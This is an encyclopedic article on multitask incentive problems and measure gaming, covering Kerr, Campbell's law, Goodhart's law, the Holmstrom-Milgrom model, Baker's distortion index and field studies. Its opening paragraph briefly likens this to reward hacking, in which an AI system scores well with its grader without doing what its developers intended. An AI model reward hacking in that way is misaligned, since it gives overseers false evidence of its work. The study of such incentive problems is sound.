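# Multitask incentive problems and the gaming of performance measures

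## Rewarding one thing while hoping for another: Kerr's folly and Campbell's law

A multitask incentive problem arises when one party hires another for work with several parts but can measure and reward only some of them. The worker then has a reason to put more effort into the measured parts and less into the rest, and sometimes to raise the measure in ways that don't help the employer. Scholars have described this pattern in factories, government offices and schools since the 1950s. AI researchers use the term reward hacking for the similar case in which an AI system scores well with its grader without doing what its developers wanted.

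A householder offers the boy next door a pound for every bag of leaves he rakes. She is the *principal*, who wants something done, and he is the *agent*, whom she engages to do it. Her *intended goal* is what she actually wants, which is a clear lawn, intact flower beds and no leaves in the drain. The *assigned objective* is what she tells him to pursue ("rake up the leaves, a pound a bag"). The *measure* is the recorded quantity that decides his pay, in this case the number of bags. If he fills the bags loosely or tops them up from the compost heap, he is *gaming* the measure, which means raising it by acts that do little or nothing for the intended goal, or that harm it.

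Suppose instead that he rakes honestly but tramples the beds and ignores the drain, because he earns nothing for looking after either. The householder still has the *multitask problem*, since her reward for bags has drawn his effort away from work that she values but does not count. Economists call the mismatch between what raises the measure and what serves the goal *distortion*. They use a formal model, the multitask principal-agent model, to work out how strongly a principal should reward a distorted measure.

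A householder who finds twenty half-empty bags by the gate does not yet know what went wrong. The boy may not have known that she cared about anything except the number of bags, in which case she should explain herself better, or he may have known and preferred the money, in which case she should pay him differently. The two classic accounts of the problem, both from the 1970s, contain a good deal of evidence about which explanation applies, though neither was written to settle the question.

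### Kerr's folly

The American management scholar Steven Kerr published the best-known account in 1975. His revised version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), has new examples but makes much the same argument. Kerr starts from the premise that people, like rats and monkeys, try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. He argues that many systems nonetheless reward behaviour that the rewarder is trying to discourage, and don't reward the behaviour that the rewarder wants.

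Kerr uses universities as an example. Society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research. Few professors win teaching prizes, which carry little money, and universities rarely punish bad teaching. Publications also help a professor get the next job, while a teaching record is hard to document. Professors who favor research for these reasons face a multitask problem, but they are not cheating. Students in the same example do cheat, because graduate schools and employers look at grades. Fraternities keep files of old examinations, and some students buy their term papers.

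Kerr also compares soldiers in two wars, an example that involves no performance measure. An American soldier in the Second World War wanted to go home, and he went home when his side had won, so it made sense for him to obey an order to take a hill. In Vietnam he went home at the end of his tour of duty, whatever the state of the war. Kerr adds that a mutineer there was far more likely to get rest and rehabilitation than to suffer for it. He admits to some oversimplification, and the two wars differed in many other ways that could explain a difference in discipline. The example is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on ignorance of the goal, since every soldier in Vietnam knew that the Pentagon wanted to win.

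The 1995 version adds a case with figures. In Broward County, Florida, three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. The person's court-appointed lawyer earned $325 for losing and $175 for winning. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 (95 per cent) ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr implies that this is unsurprising given the fees. But the rate might be high even with flat fees, since relatives presumably seldom start such a proceeding over someone who is plainly well, so a comparison with a county that paid flat fees would make the evidence stronger.

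### An insurer and a manufacturer

His most detailed case comes from the group health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. The firm wanted surgical claims paid accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint from policyholders. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but usually said nothing when they were overpaid, so the count mostly caught underpayments.

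The physician's statement often left it unclear which of two operations the patient had had, and the two paid different benefits. A clerk could write to ask, but the firm also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days of receipt, and writing would lower that percentage. Paying the larger sum at once was best on both measures. New clerks in more than one section soon learned the informal norm "When in doubt, pay it out!"

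The firm gave annual raises of 5 per cent to "outstanding" workers, limited to two per section, and 4 per cent to "above average" workers, which normally meant everybody else. Workers whose negligence might have cost them their jobs at another company got 3 per cent, only two percentage points less than the best workers. But an employee with three or more absences or late arrivals in any six months lost the entire raise. According to Kerr, the firm hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and so got attendance.

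The firm counted absences rather than days missed, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. A worker who was out sick for the second time and risked a third absence could stay away until the first was more than six months old. Younger workers usually came back when their salary stopped and sickness benefit took over. Those with twenty years' service had less reason to hurry back, because their benefit was 90 per cent of normal salary, tax-free.

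In the 1975 version of the article, Kerr thought that the small raises partly neutralised the pressure to overpay, but in the 1995 version he wrote that they made the situation worse. His own details favour the earlier reading. An error lowered a clerk's raise by only one percentage point, and he reports that employees therefore tended to ignore the pay-it-out norm. Weak rewards gave the clerks little reason either to work hard or to game the measure.

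Kerr's later article *Organizational Rewards* describes one of the world's largest insurers, which may be the same firm, though Kerr does not say. Its performance measures were poor, but nobody bothered to exploit them because it paid its best performers hardly more than its worst. Management then increased the rewards before fixing the measures, and many employees began to compete in harmful ways and to game the numbers. This is a practitioner's anecdote without figures. If it is accurate, though, misunderstanding of the firm's goals cannot be the main explanation for the gaming, because by Kerr's account employees knew as much about those goals before the change as after it, while the rewards had grown.

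The survey of the manufacturing company, which Kerr used in the 1975 article, points the other way. It asked employees at different levels in two divisions whether they would expect approval or disapproval for acts such as setting very easy goals and then meeting them, or always agreeing with the boss. Lower-level employees were more likely than senior managers to expect approval. The update condenses the material into a list of common follies. Managers hope for challenging "stretch" objectives but often reward people for making the numbers. They hope for candour and early reports of bad news but reward good news "whether it's true or not".

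Kerr recalls in a postscript that he added the survey data as part of a compromise after reviewers disliked the tone of his manuscript. The survey also records beliefs about what would be approved, which may differ from what the company rewarded. Still, it suggests that people in the same company could have different ideas about what the company wanted. A junior employee might set an easy target because he believes that is what his superiors want.

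### When the rewarder wants what it rewards

Kerr gives several reasons why such systems persist. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, which may work in highly predictable jobs but elsewhere lead to what sociologists call *goal displacement*, in which means become ends. Managers also pay too much attention to visible behaviour, such as scoring baskets, and too little to passing the ball. Morality or equity can also outweigh efficiency. For example, keeping the same men in combat until victory would give them a reason to win but spread the risk of war unfairly.

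Kerr calls the remaining cause hypocrisy. In some of his examples, the rewarder may have been getting the desired behaviour all along, despite claiming to want something else. Candidates for judgeships in the United States, for example, promise to be tough on crime, but Kerr notes that in many jurisdictions defence attorneys largely fund their campaigns, while the law bars prosecutors from contributing.

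This makes any case of gaming harder to interpret. A sales director might circulate a code of honest selling but promote whoever books the most revenue. If her staff then mislead customers, they will seem to an outsider to be gaming the revenue figure. But if revenue is what she privately wants, they are obeying her, having inferred her goal from her promotions more accurately than the outsider did from her code. If she learns of the deception and leaves the reward unchanged, that suggests she wanted the revenue, since a principal who wanted honest selling would have a reason to change it. However, managers also leave bad systems in place out of inertia.

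Kerr's 1975 article considers three remedies. A firm could hire only people whose goals already match its own, train its employees to adopt its goals, or change its rewards. Kerr favours changing the rewards, the only one of the three remedies that remains in the 1995 text. He advises managers to start by finding out what behaviour they currently reward, and expects the answer to surprise them. He does not believe that formal rewards determine everything people do. Some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing the job well, but in those cases, he writes, the rewarder "is only a fortunate bystander". This is a significant concession, because it means that some agents adopt the intended goal even when the rewards discourage it.

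In *Organizational Rewards*, Kerr says that organisations should define the outcome first, then measure it, and only then reward it. A definition is good enough when low-level workers can see what it implies for their own tasks, and many organisations fail at this step. Kerr would ask executives on a training course to put their organisations' mission statements in a shoebox. He then read one out and asked those who recognised it as theirs to raise a hand, and hands went up from an airline, a pharmaceutical firm, a plumbing supplies company and the US Coast Guard. A goal stated that generally leaves a claims clerk with little to go on except the numbers.

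Kerr is confident that a firm can measure whatever it can define, and reward whatever it can measure. Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, objects that much of the later accounting literature reduced the reward system to incentive pay and assumed that measurement and pay were enough to produce the behaviour a firm wants. Drawing on work in economics and psychology, he suggests that relying heavily on incentives may be self-fulfilling, and so do harm.

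### Campbell's law

Kerr looked at the rewards that individuals face. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, approached the same problem through statistics. In a mid-1970s paper on assessing planned social change (later reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011), he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it will be, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers combine these two claims as Campbell's law. Campbell himself called them "pessimistic laws", vouched for them only in the United States, and described his evidence as predominantly anecdotal.

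Either claim can hold without the other. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that they solve. Officers could leave citizens' complaints unrecorded, or delay recording a complaint until they had solved the case. That makes the rate false, but the police may go on catching burglars much as before. The reverse happened at an employment office that the sociologist Peter Blau studied. Staff whose superiors rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a practice that administrators call creaming. Each placement could be genuine, so the count was accurate even though the service had got worse.

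Rewarding a measure sometimes corrupts both the measure and the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that, in plea bargaining, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the clearance rate, the share of crimes the police count as solved. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes he confessed to. The clearance rate was therefore wrong, and the courts were most lenient with the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

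Campbell offers one comparison that comes close to testing his claim that use corrupts indicators. Chicago had elaborate safeguards for voting and few for census-taking, yet people in the region distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. He thought they were right, and attributed the difference to how the figures were used. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had based political decisions on the census until shortly before he wrote. The comparison relies on reputation rather than measured error, and votes and censuses differ in other ways, but it does compare a heavily used figure with a little-used one in the same city.

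His evidence on distorted processes is broader and includes Soviet factory targets. The value, weight and number of a factory's products had all been useful measures of its productivity before planners made them targets. Under a target for value, factories kept to a single product to avoid losing time retooling. A nail factory made its largest nails when the target was weight and its smallest when the target was number. Each target led to its own surplus of unneeded goods, so replacing one with another was no solution.

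The American military introduced the body count in Vietnam as a reform. It replaced unbelievably large estimates of enemy casualties with a conservative, verifiable figure, the number of bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. Superiors then used the count to judge battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside control of territory, or in place of it. Campbell claims that Lieutenant Calley, who took part in the massacre at My Lai, "was merely engaged in getting bodies to count", but offers no testimony to support this account of Calley's motives.

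Campbell assumed, like many others, that using several imperfect indicators would do less harm than using one, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this as early as 1956. Kerr's example of the insurer gives Ridgway some support, because its second measure, speed of payment, left clerks no honest way to settle an ambiguous claim.

The British economist Charles Goodhart coined Goodhart's law in 1975 as what he calls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) "a humorous, throwaway line". It concerns statistical relationships. Central banks targeted whichever monetary aggregate had tracked incomes and inflation best, and the relationship then broke down. This can happen without anyone falsifying a figure or neglecting a task. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *Improving ratings*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the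 auditing of British universities. Her version keeps Campbell's point about the indicator but omits his point about the process.

### What the agent understood

Each of these cases could have any of three causes, all of which can produce the same result, such as the half-empty bags. The principal may have conveyed the goal only as a number, so that the boy next door knows about the bags but not the drain. Kerr's junior manufacturing employees may have been in roughly this position. Or the agent may have understood the goal but been rewarded more for doing something else, as with the soldier in Vietnam. Or the agent may have come to mistake the measure for the goal, which psychologists and accounting researchers call *surrogation*. Campbell describes Lieutenant Calley this way.

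The obvious place to start is with records of what the principal told the agent, such as instructions, contracts and training materials, which often survive. These don't show everything the agent took in, so it helps to have the agent's own account of what the work is for, preferably from before anyone complained about the work.

Concealment is also informative, because an officer who holds back a complaint until he has solved the case knows what the record is supposed to show and expects somebody to object. An observer learns less from open gaming, since people may see nothing wrong with it or their superiors may be complicit.

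The best evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. Suppose the householder explains about the drain but still pays by the bag. A boy who had not known may well clear it, at least if it takes him only a few minutes, but a boy who already knew has no reason to change. Suppose instead that she says nothing more and switches to a flat fee. A boy who was padding the bags for money should stop. A boy who has come to think of full bags as the job itself may go on filling them even though his pay no longer depends on the number, which would distinguish surrogation from ordinary self-interest.

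An organisation can also move from one condition to another without anyone deciding to. The first person at the insurance company who told a colleague to pay when in doubt must have known what the doubt was about, and that the firm wanted to pay the correct sum. A clerk who joined some years later may have learned the rule in her first week from people who no longer explained the reason for it.

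## The multitask principal-agent model

Economic theory has mostly dealt with agents who understand what the principal wants but earn more by doing something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model of this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, a question that had little to do with cheating.

In older models of incentive pay, an agent has a single task, and his results depend on both effort and luck. Pay that rises with results makes him work harder but also makes his income depend on luck, so his employer should choose a bonus that balances these effects. Unless luck matters enormously, she should offer at least some bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks and showed that a fixed wage can then be best, even when the employer has a good performance measure and the agent responds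 strongly to money.

### Effort, pay and risk

The boy raking leaves has two tasks, raking and looking after the flower beds and drain. He chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ for raking and t₂ for care, and the pair t = (t₁, t₂) is his *effort vector*. An agent with more tasks has a longer vector. The boy's effort has a private cost, C(t), which measures his tiredness and lost time in money, and brings the householder a benefit, B(t).

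The householder can't see his effort, only a signal of it, the number of bags, which also depends on the wind and on how wet the leaves are. In the simplest version of the model, the signal is x = t₁ + e, where e is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of s². She pays him a fixed sum b plus a bonus a₁ for each unit of the signal, so his pay is b + a₁x, which doesn't depend on t₂.

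Luck makes this pay uncertain, and the boy dislikes uncertainty. The number r measures how much he dislikes it. He would give up ½·r·s²·a₁² of his average pay to be rid of the risk, so the job is worth this much to him:

b + a₁t₁ − C(t) − ½·r·s²·a₁²

The householder, who doesn't mind risk, expects to gain B(t) − b − a₁t₁. Adding the two amounts makes the pay cancel, because it only moves money from her to him. Their joint surplus is

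B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·s²·a₁²

She can set the fixed sum b to divide this surplus in any way they agree on. The best bonus therefore maximizes the joint surplus, given that the boy will choose his efforts to suit himself.

The model considers only pay that rises in a straight line with measured performance, although real employers also use thresholds, caps and prizes. Holmstrom and Milgrom had defended this assumption in a 1987 paper, showing that a straight-line contract is the best one in their setting if the agent works continuously and can see how he is doing as he goes along. They thought the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month or a quarter, and admitted to applying it more widely.

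### A bonus for one of two tasks

The boy rakes until C₁ = a₁, where C₁ is the cost to him of one more unit of raking and a₁ is the bonus it earns. Care of the beds earns nothing, so he looks after them until C₂ = 0, where C₂ is the net cost to him of one more unit of care.

C₂ can be zero at a positive amount of care only if the boy would take some care unpaid, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. Older models usually treated all work as unpleasant, but in theirs a worker may enjoy his job up to some limit and needs an incentive only to work beyond it.

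Suppose the householder raises the bonus slightly. Let C₁₁ be the rate at which the marginal cost of raking rises as the worker does more of it, and let C₂₂ be the same rate for care. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which a unit of raking raises the marginal cost of care. If raking tires the worker for the other task, C₁₂ is positive, and each additional unit of raking reduces care by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. Raking increases by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit added to the bonus.

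With B₁ and B₂ for the value to her of one more unit of raking and of care, an additional unit of raking is worth only B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, since she loses some care. It costs the boy a₁. Raising the bonus also adds r·s²·a₁ to the cost of risk. At the best bonus the gain from a small increase equals the added cost of risk:

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − a₁) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = r·s²·a₁

Solving for the bonus gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the case in which the principal can measure only one of two tasks:

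a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The denominator contains the older trade-off, in which more noise or greater risk aversion means a smaller bonus. The numerator is new, and its second term is the value of the care that each unit of raking displaces. The householder subtracts this value when setting the bonus for raking. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and this term disappears.

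Suppose, for example, that the boy's cost is C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + 0.5·t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂), where the last part is the pleasure he takes in working. Let the two tasks be equally valuable, so that B = t₁ + t₂, and let r·s² = 1. Then C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5, and the best bonus is 0.5/1.75, or 0.286. His efforts are t₁ = (2 + 4a₁)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2a₁)/3. The table compares that bonus with three others. Negative costs mean that he enjoys the job on balance.

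| Bonus | Raking | Care | Value to householder | Boy's cost | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 | −0.667 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 0.286 | 1.048 | 0.476 | 1.524 | −0.612 | 0.041 | 2.095 |
| 0.571 | 1.429 | 0.286 | 1.714 | −0.449 | 0.163 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 |

The best bonus raises the surplus from 2.00 to about 2.10, a gain of 5 per cent. Doubling that bonus eliminates the gain. A bonus of 1 pays the boy the full value of his raking. This would be ideal if raking were his only task and luck played no part, but he stops looking after the beds and the surplus falls to 1.50. The value of his work to the householder is still highest in this last row. If she considers only that value and forgets that she must compensate him for effort and risk, she will set the bonus too high.

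Most of the lost surplus comes from the unmeasured task, so more accurate counting would recover less than half of it. With no noise at all, the best bonus would be 0.5 and the surplus about 2.17. If the householder could see both efforts and reward them directly, the surplus would be 2.67.

Suppose next that care is worth twice as much as raking, so that B = t₁ + 2t₂. The numerator of the formula becomes 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the householder should pay a fixed wage. This holds however noisy the measure is, so she should ignore even a perfect count of the bags. If care were worth still more, the formula would give a negative bonus, a charge for every bag. But the boy could avoid the charge by leaving full bags in the shed. When an agent can lower the measure without any loss to himself, the lowest useful bonus may be zero.

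Raking may instead make care easier, perhaps because the boy can see the drain once the leaves are off it, in which case C₁₂ is negative. If C₁₂ is −0.5 in the example where the tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus rises to 0.857. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teachers, whose bonus for teaching basic skills should be larger if that work makes it easier to teach children to think. The householder therefore needs to know how much harder or easier raking makes care, which she may find more difficult to learn than the number of bags.

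### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a stronger result for a contractor who remodels a house. Home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, even though delays can be very disruptive for the homeowner and commercial building contracts commonly include such incentives.

In their account, the contractor divides his attention between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she can't. His liking for the work depends only on the total attention he gives. He likes working up to some positive amount T and dislikes going beyond it. The homeowner values both punctuality and care, but the job is worth nothing to her if he takes no care. Their Proposition 1 is that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

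The proof compares three kinds of contract. On a fixed wage, the agent works for a total time T, where his cost is lowest, and doesn't mind how he divides that time between tasks. The homeowner therefore asks for the division she likes best. If she values that division at B*, which is positive, the joint surplus is B* − C(T).

With any positive bonus for punctuality, moving an hour from care to punctuality raises his expected pay without changing his cost. He therefore moves every hour, and the job becomes worthless. The joint surplus is then minus his cost, less any cost of risk. It cannot exceed −C(T), so the fixed wage is better by at least B*.

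A negative bonus makes him spend no time on punctuality and at most T on care. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner could get him to spend all of T on care just by asking, so the penalty cannot improve on the fixed wage either. Risk can only make the alternatives to a fixed wage worse, so the result doesn't depend on it.

The proof assumes that an hour of one kind of attention exactly replaces an hour of the other, and that a job done without care has no value. Both assumptions are extreme. A kitchen that a careless builder finishes on time is still worth something, and in the leaf example, where neither assumption holds, a modest bonus did some good. The proposition is best read as a limiting case that shows why employers might keep bonuses small. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler reason for the missing clauses, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and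 this would nullify an agreed completion date.

The more general prediction is that employers will avoid explicit performance pay when a worker has many chances to shift effort between activities. Prendergast (1999) applies this prediction to complex jobs in general.

### What the agent knows

Under the fixed wage, the contractor divides his time as the homeowner requests, because he is indifferent among many ways of dividing it and, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's words, "willing to follow the principal's preference". For this to work, he must know what she prefers, including how much care she wants relative to speed, even though neither of them can measure care. In the proof, she instructs him to choose the best division, and he does so without error.

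The builder will not work beyond T for nothing, and he follows her wishes about how to spend his time only because he has no preference of his own. If he even slightly preferred carpentry to tidying up, he would do too much carpentry. Any bonus, however small, also makes him disregard her wishes completely, though real builders would presumably respond more gradually.

In the numerical example, the boy's knowledge does not affect his choices. His costs have a single lowest point, so on a fixed wage he puts 0.667 into each task whether or not anyone has told him about the drain. He would also respond to a bonus in the same way whether or not he knew.

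Neither version includes an agent who tries to do what the principal wants but misunderstands it, so everything that goes wrong in the model results from how the agent is paid. This is an assumption, and a good fit to behavior in a real workplace does not confirm it. Workers who took a new bonus to mean that their employer now cares mainly about output would also neglect quality, as the model predicts.

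### Ownership, outside work and job design

Weakening the bonus protects effort on the unmeasured task but reduces effort on the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore consider what else a principal can change, starting with who owns the equipment or customer goodwill whose value the work may raise or lower.

Suppose a driver delivers parcels, which the firm can count, and also looks after a van, whose true change in value the firm can't measure. If the firm owns the van, a bonus per parcel leads him to neglect it, and in the model the firm does best with a fixed wage. If he owns the van, he bears the cost of neglect himself. A fixed wage would then lead him to spend too much time looking after it, so he needs a strong incentive to deliver. Owning the van also exposes him to more risk, so this arrangement is better when he can tolerate risk, the van's value is fairly predictable and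 the count of deliveries is accurate.

The model offers an explanation for why firms give employees *low-powered incentives* compared with those independent contractors face. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite hamburger chains, which at the time owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar.

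Holmstrom and Milgrom also use research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on American makers of electronic components, many of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of an employed sales force. The model predicts this pattern, but they offer a second explanation from the same model. A firm that can't measure a salesperson's work may employ her mainly to stop her from selling other companies' products.

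Restrictions of this kind also protect effort, because an agent who can't do a competing activity gives up less by doing the wanted one. Suppose an hour of an accountant's work is worth £20 to her firm, and t hours of private work during the day earn her £(30t − 5t²). She will do private work until another hour of it earns no more than her commission. If her commission is £5 an hour, she does 2.5 hours of private work and makes £43.75 from it, which is less than the £50 of work the firm loses, so the firm should forbid it. At £15 an hour, she does only 1.5 hours and makes £33.75 while the firm loses £30, so the firm should allow it.

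In the model, firms therefore impose stricter rules on employees with weaker incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. A firm may even do best to forbid the more valuable of two private activities if employees would spend far too much time on it.

The principal can also split the work between workers. In the model, two identical workers share many small tasks. Each task should belong to only one of them, because giving both an incentive for it would expose both to the same measurement error. The principal should then give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives and a lighter load. For example, a school might hire one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking.

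Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model "caricatures" how firms construct jobs. A machinist, for example, can't be responsible for the quantity of parts while a colleague is responsible for their quality. Corts (2007) reaches a different conclusion about sharing, finding that teams with joint responsibility are better when the multitask problem is severe or the additional risk costs little.

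Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms should choose managers whose own preferences lean toward whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then tie pay closely to what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences to prevent neglect of the rest. For example, a company might appoint a chief executive who cares about the environment and tie little of her pay to environmental results. Kerr suggested hiring people who share the firm's goals, whereas Chaigneau's firm deliberately hires a biased manager and uses the bonus to offset the bias.

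### Distortion as an angle

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula requires a lot of information about the agent's costs. The economist George Baker looked for a way to describe the performance measure itself. His *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that paying on a measure other than the principal's own objective generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) then described measures by how noisy they are and how badly they distort effort.

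The model quantifies distortion with two vectors. The vector f lists what a unit of each act open to the agent is worth to the principal, and g lists how much a unit of each act raises the performance measure. If the agent does the acts in amounts t, the principal's value is f·t, the sum of each amount times its worth, and the measure is g·t. The agent's cost is |t|²/2, half the sum of the squared amounts. With a bonus of a per unit of the measure, he chooses t = a·g, so he divides his effort among the acts in proportion to how much each raises the measure.

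Leaving noise aside, the joint surplus is a(f·g) − a²|g|²/2, and it is largest when a = f·g/|g|². The best possible surplus, with effort equal to f, is |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal that the principal can reach with this measure:

(f·g)² / (|f|²·|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. A measure that points in the same direction as the value has an angle of zero and loses no surplus, while one at right angles to it is useless for setting pay. The cosine of θ is Baker's index. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde 2006) showed that the square of this index is the share of surplus obtained. Noise multiplies this share by a separate factor, 1/(1 + r·s²/|g|²).

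The boy can perform three acts, listed here in order as raking, clearing the drain, and padding the bags with compost. The householder values the first two equally and the padding not at all, so f = (1, 1, 0) and the ideal surplus is 1. If she counts only real leaves, g = (1, 0, 0). The best bonus is 1, the boy rakes and ignores the drain, and the surplus is one half. If she counts bags without looking inside, g = (1, 0, 1) and the best bonus falls to one half. The boy then does half a unit of raking and half a unit of padding at a total cost of a quarter, and the surplus is also a quarter. If she kept the bonus at 1, he would produce one unit of value at a cost of one unit, leaving no surplus.

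The padding is pure gaming. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) defines manipulation as a kind of distortion in which g includes acts that f does not. It also describes a subtler kind, in which the agent learns something during the year that the principal did not foresee. For example, a sales manager who has already met his target in December can delay a sale until January.

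A measure that can be manipulated may still be the best one available. If the householder could find a measure that rewarded raking, drain-clearing and padding equally, g would be (1, 1, 1) and the surplus would be two-thirds, compared with one-half from an accurate count of leaves. The benefit of rewarding drain-clearing as well as raking would outweigh the harm from padding.

This version of the model is more favorable to bonuses than Holmstrom and Milgrom's. With an effort cost of |t|²/2, the boy does nothing on a fixed wage, and raking more does not make care any harder. A bonus therefore displaces no voluntary care, and some bonus is always worthwhile as long as the measure is even roughly aligned with the value of his work. Apart from noise, its only drawback is that it pays for some wasted effort.

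Budde's main point is that the plain cosine works only when the acts are equally costly and don't affect each other. In his example, the principal values just one of two acts, while the measure rewards both equally, and doing either makes the other easier. The cosine rule implies that the principal can reach half of the ideal surplus, but she can reach three-quarters, because even an ideal agent would do some of the act that has no value in itself to make the other easier. If the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, she does better with this distorted measure than with an undistorted one that has half its noise variance, because the distorted measure responds more strongly to effort and so lets her use a smaller bonus.

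### How car dealers set bonuses

Gibbs and colleagues examined whether real principals behave as these theories say a well-informed principal should. In March 1999 they sent surveys to 1,203 American car dealerships and received at least one reply from 326. Managers described their bonuses and rated each performance measure from 1 to 5 on several properties, including how much it reflected things outside their control, encouraged cooperation with other departments, and motivated them to manipulate it.

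Most dealerships paid managers mainly on some measure of profit. As the theory predicts, bonuses tended to be smaller in service departments and in businesses that emphasised customer service, where much of the work is hard to measure. Bonuses were larger when the measure encouraged cooperation. Department managers also had smaller bonuses when their measure depended more on things they couldn't control. However, *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that researchers had generally found weak support for the idea that employers reduce incentive pay when luck matters more.

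The results on manipulation fit the predictions less well. The main bonus was not significantly smaller when managers rated its measure as easy to manipulate. Managers also rated the measures behind main bonuses as easier to manipulate than those behind second and third bonuses, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that dealers have little to choose from except profit figures, and so handle manipulation in other ways. Second and third bonuses were larger when their measures were harder to manipulate than the main bonus's measure. Discretionary bonuses, which superiors award on their own judgement, were smaller when a manager had already earned a large bonus on a measure that was easy to manipulate.

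When bonuses are discretionary, a firm can promise one for good judgement and then decline to pay it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that better objective measures can sometimes make such promises more credible. Better measures make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word.

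In the survey, managers who thought their measure invited manipulation also said that missing its target would do more harm to their promotion, pay and job security. Gibbs and colleagues interpret this as employers using promotion and dismissal to deter manipulation. The causation could easily run the other way, because managers who may lose their jobs over a target have more reason to manipulate the measure. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers warn that managers may give higher ratings on such questions when a measure is heavily weighted.

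Whichever way the causation runs, the ratings are evidence that many of these managers knew a profit figure can differ from the performance it is meant to measure. A manager who reports being tempted to manipulate the figure has to know this. The survey did not cover whether they had acted on that knowledge.

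## Factory and clerical workers paid for quantity

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for quantity lowers quality if the employer can't observe quality. This prediction is hard to test because researchers need data on quality, and an employer who has the same data can use them to discourage poor work. In a well-known study by the economist Edward Lazear, installers of car windscreens kept up their quality on piece rates, but they had to redo bad installations at their own cost. A fair test needs a workplace where researchers can observe mistakes that workers believe will go unnoticed.

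### Secret inspection in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) created these conditions at five manufacturers of clocks and electronics in Fujian, in south-eastern China. Between 2009 and 2012 they studied 126 workers in simple supporting jobs, such as packing wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. Managers counted what each worker produced, but checked at most 5 per cent of the products for defects and did not record who had made each one. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret, either in a separate room or when the workers were off duty.

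A worker packing alarms might misplace a label or fold the instruction sheet badly, and the inspectors counted each mistake separately. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made in an hour divided by the number she could have made.

Each session typically lasted three days. After a baseline round on normal pay, the researchers randomly chose half the workers to receive a letter offering a bonus. In one clock factory, the letter promised 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 in an hour, at a time when the average worker was making 597. The rest received a letter with no offer, which in that factory said only "Thanks for your unceasing hard work." The two groups then swapped letters for another round. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment. The bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

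Workers produced about 16 per cent more under the bonus than under the thank-you letter. Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate also rose, by 72 per cent, but this estimate depends heavily on how many hours were free of defects. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Zero has no logarithm, and the rate was zero in about a quarter of the hours, so they added one ten-millionth to every observation. On the resulting scale, going from no defects in an hour to one is an enormous increase. The researchers report that changing the added amount does not alter their results. The simple average defect rate rose by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

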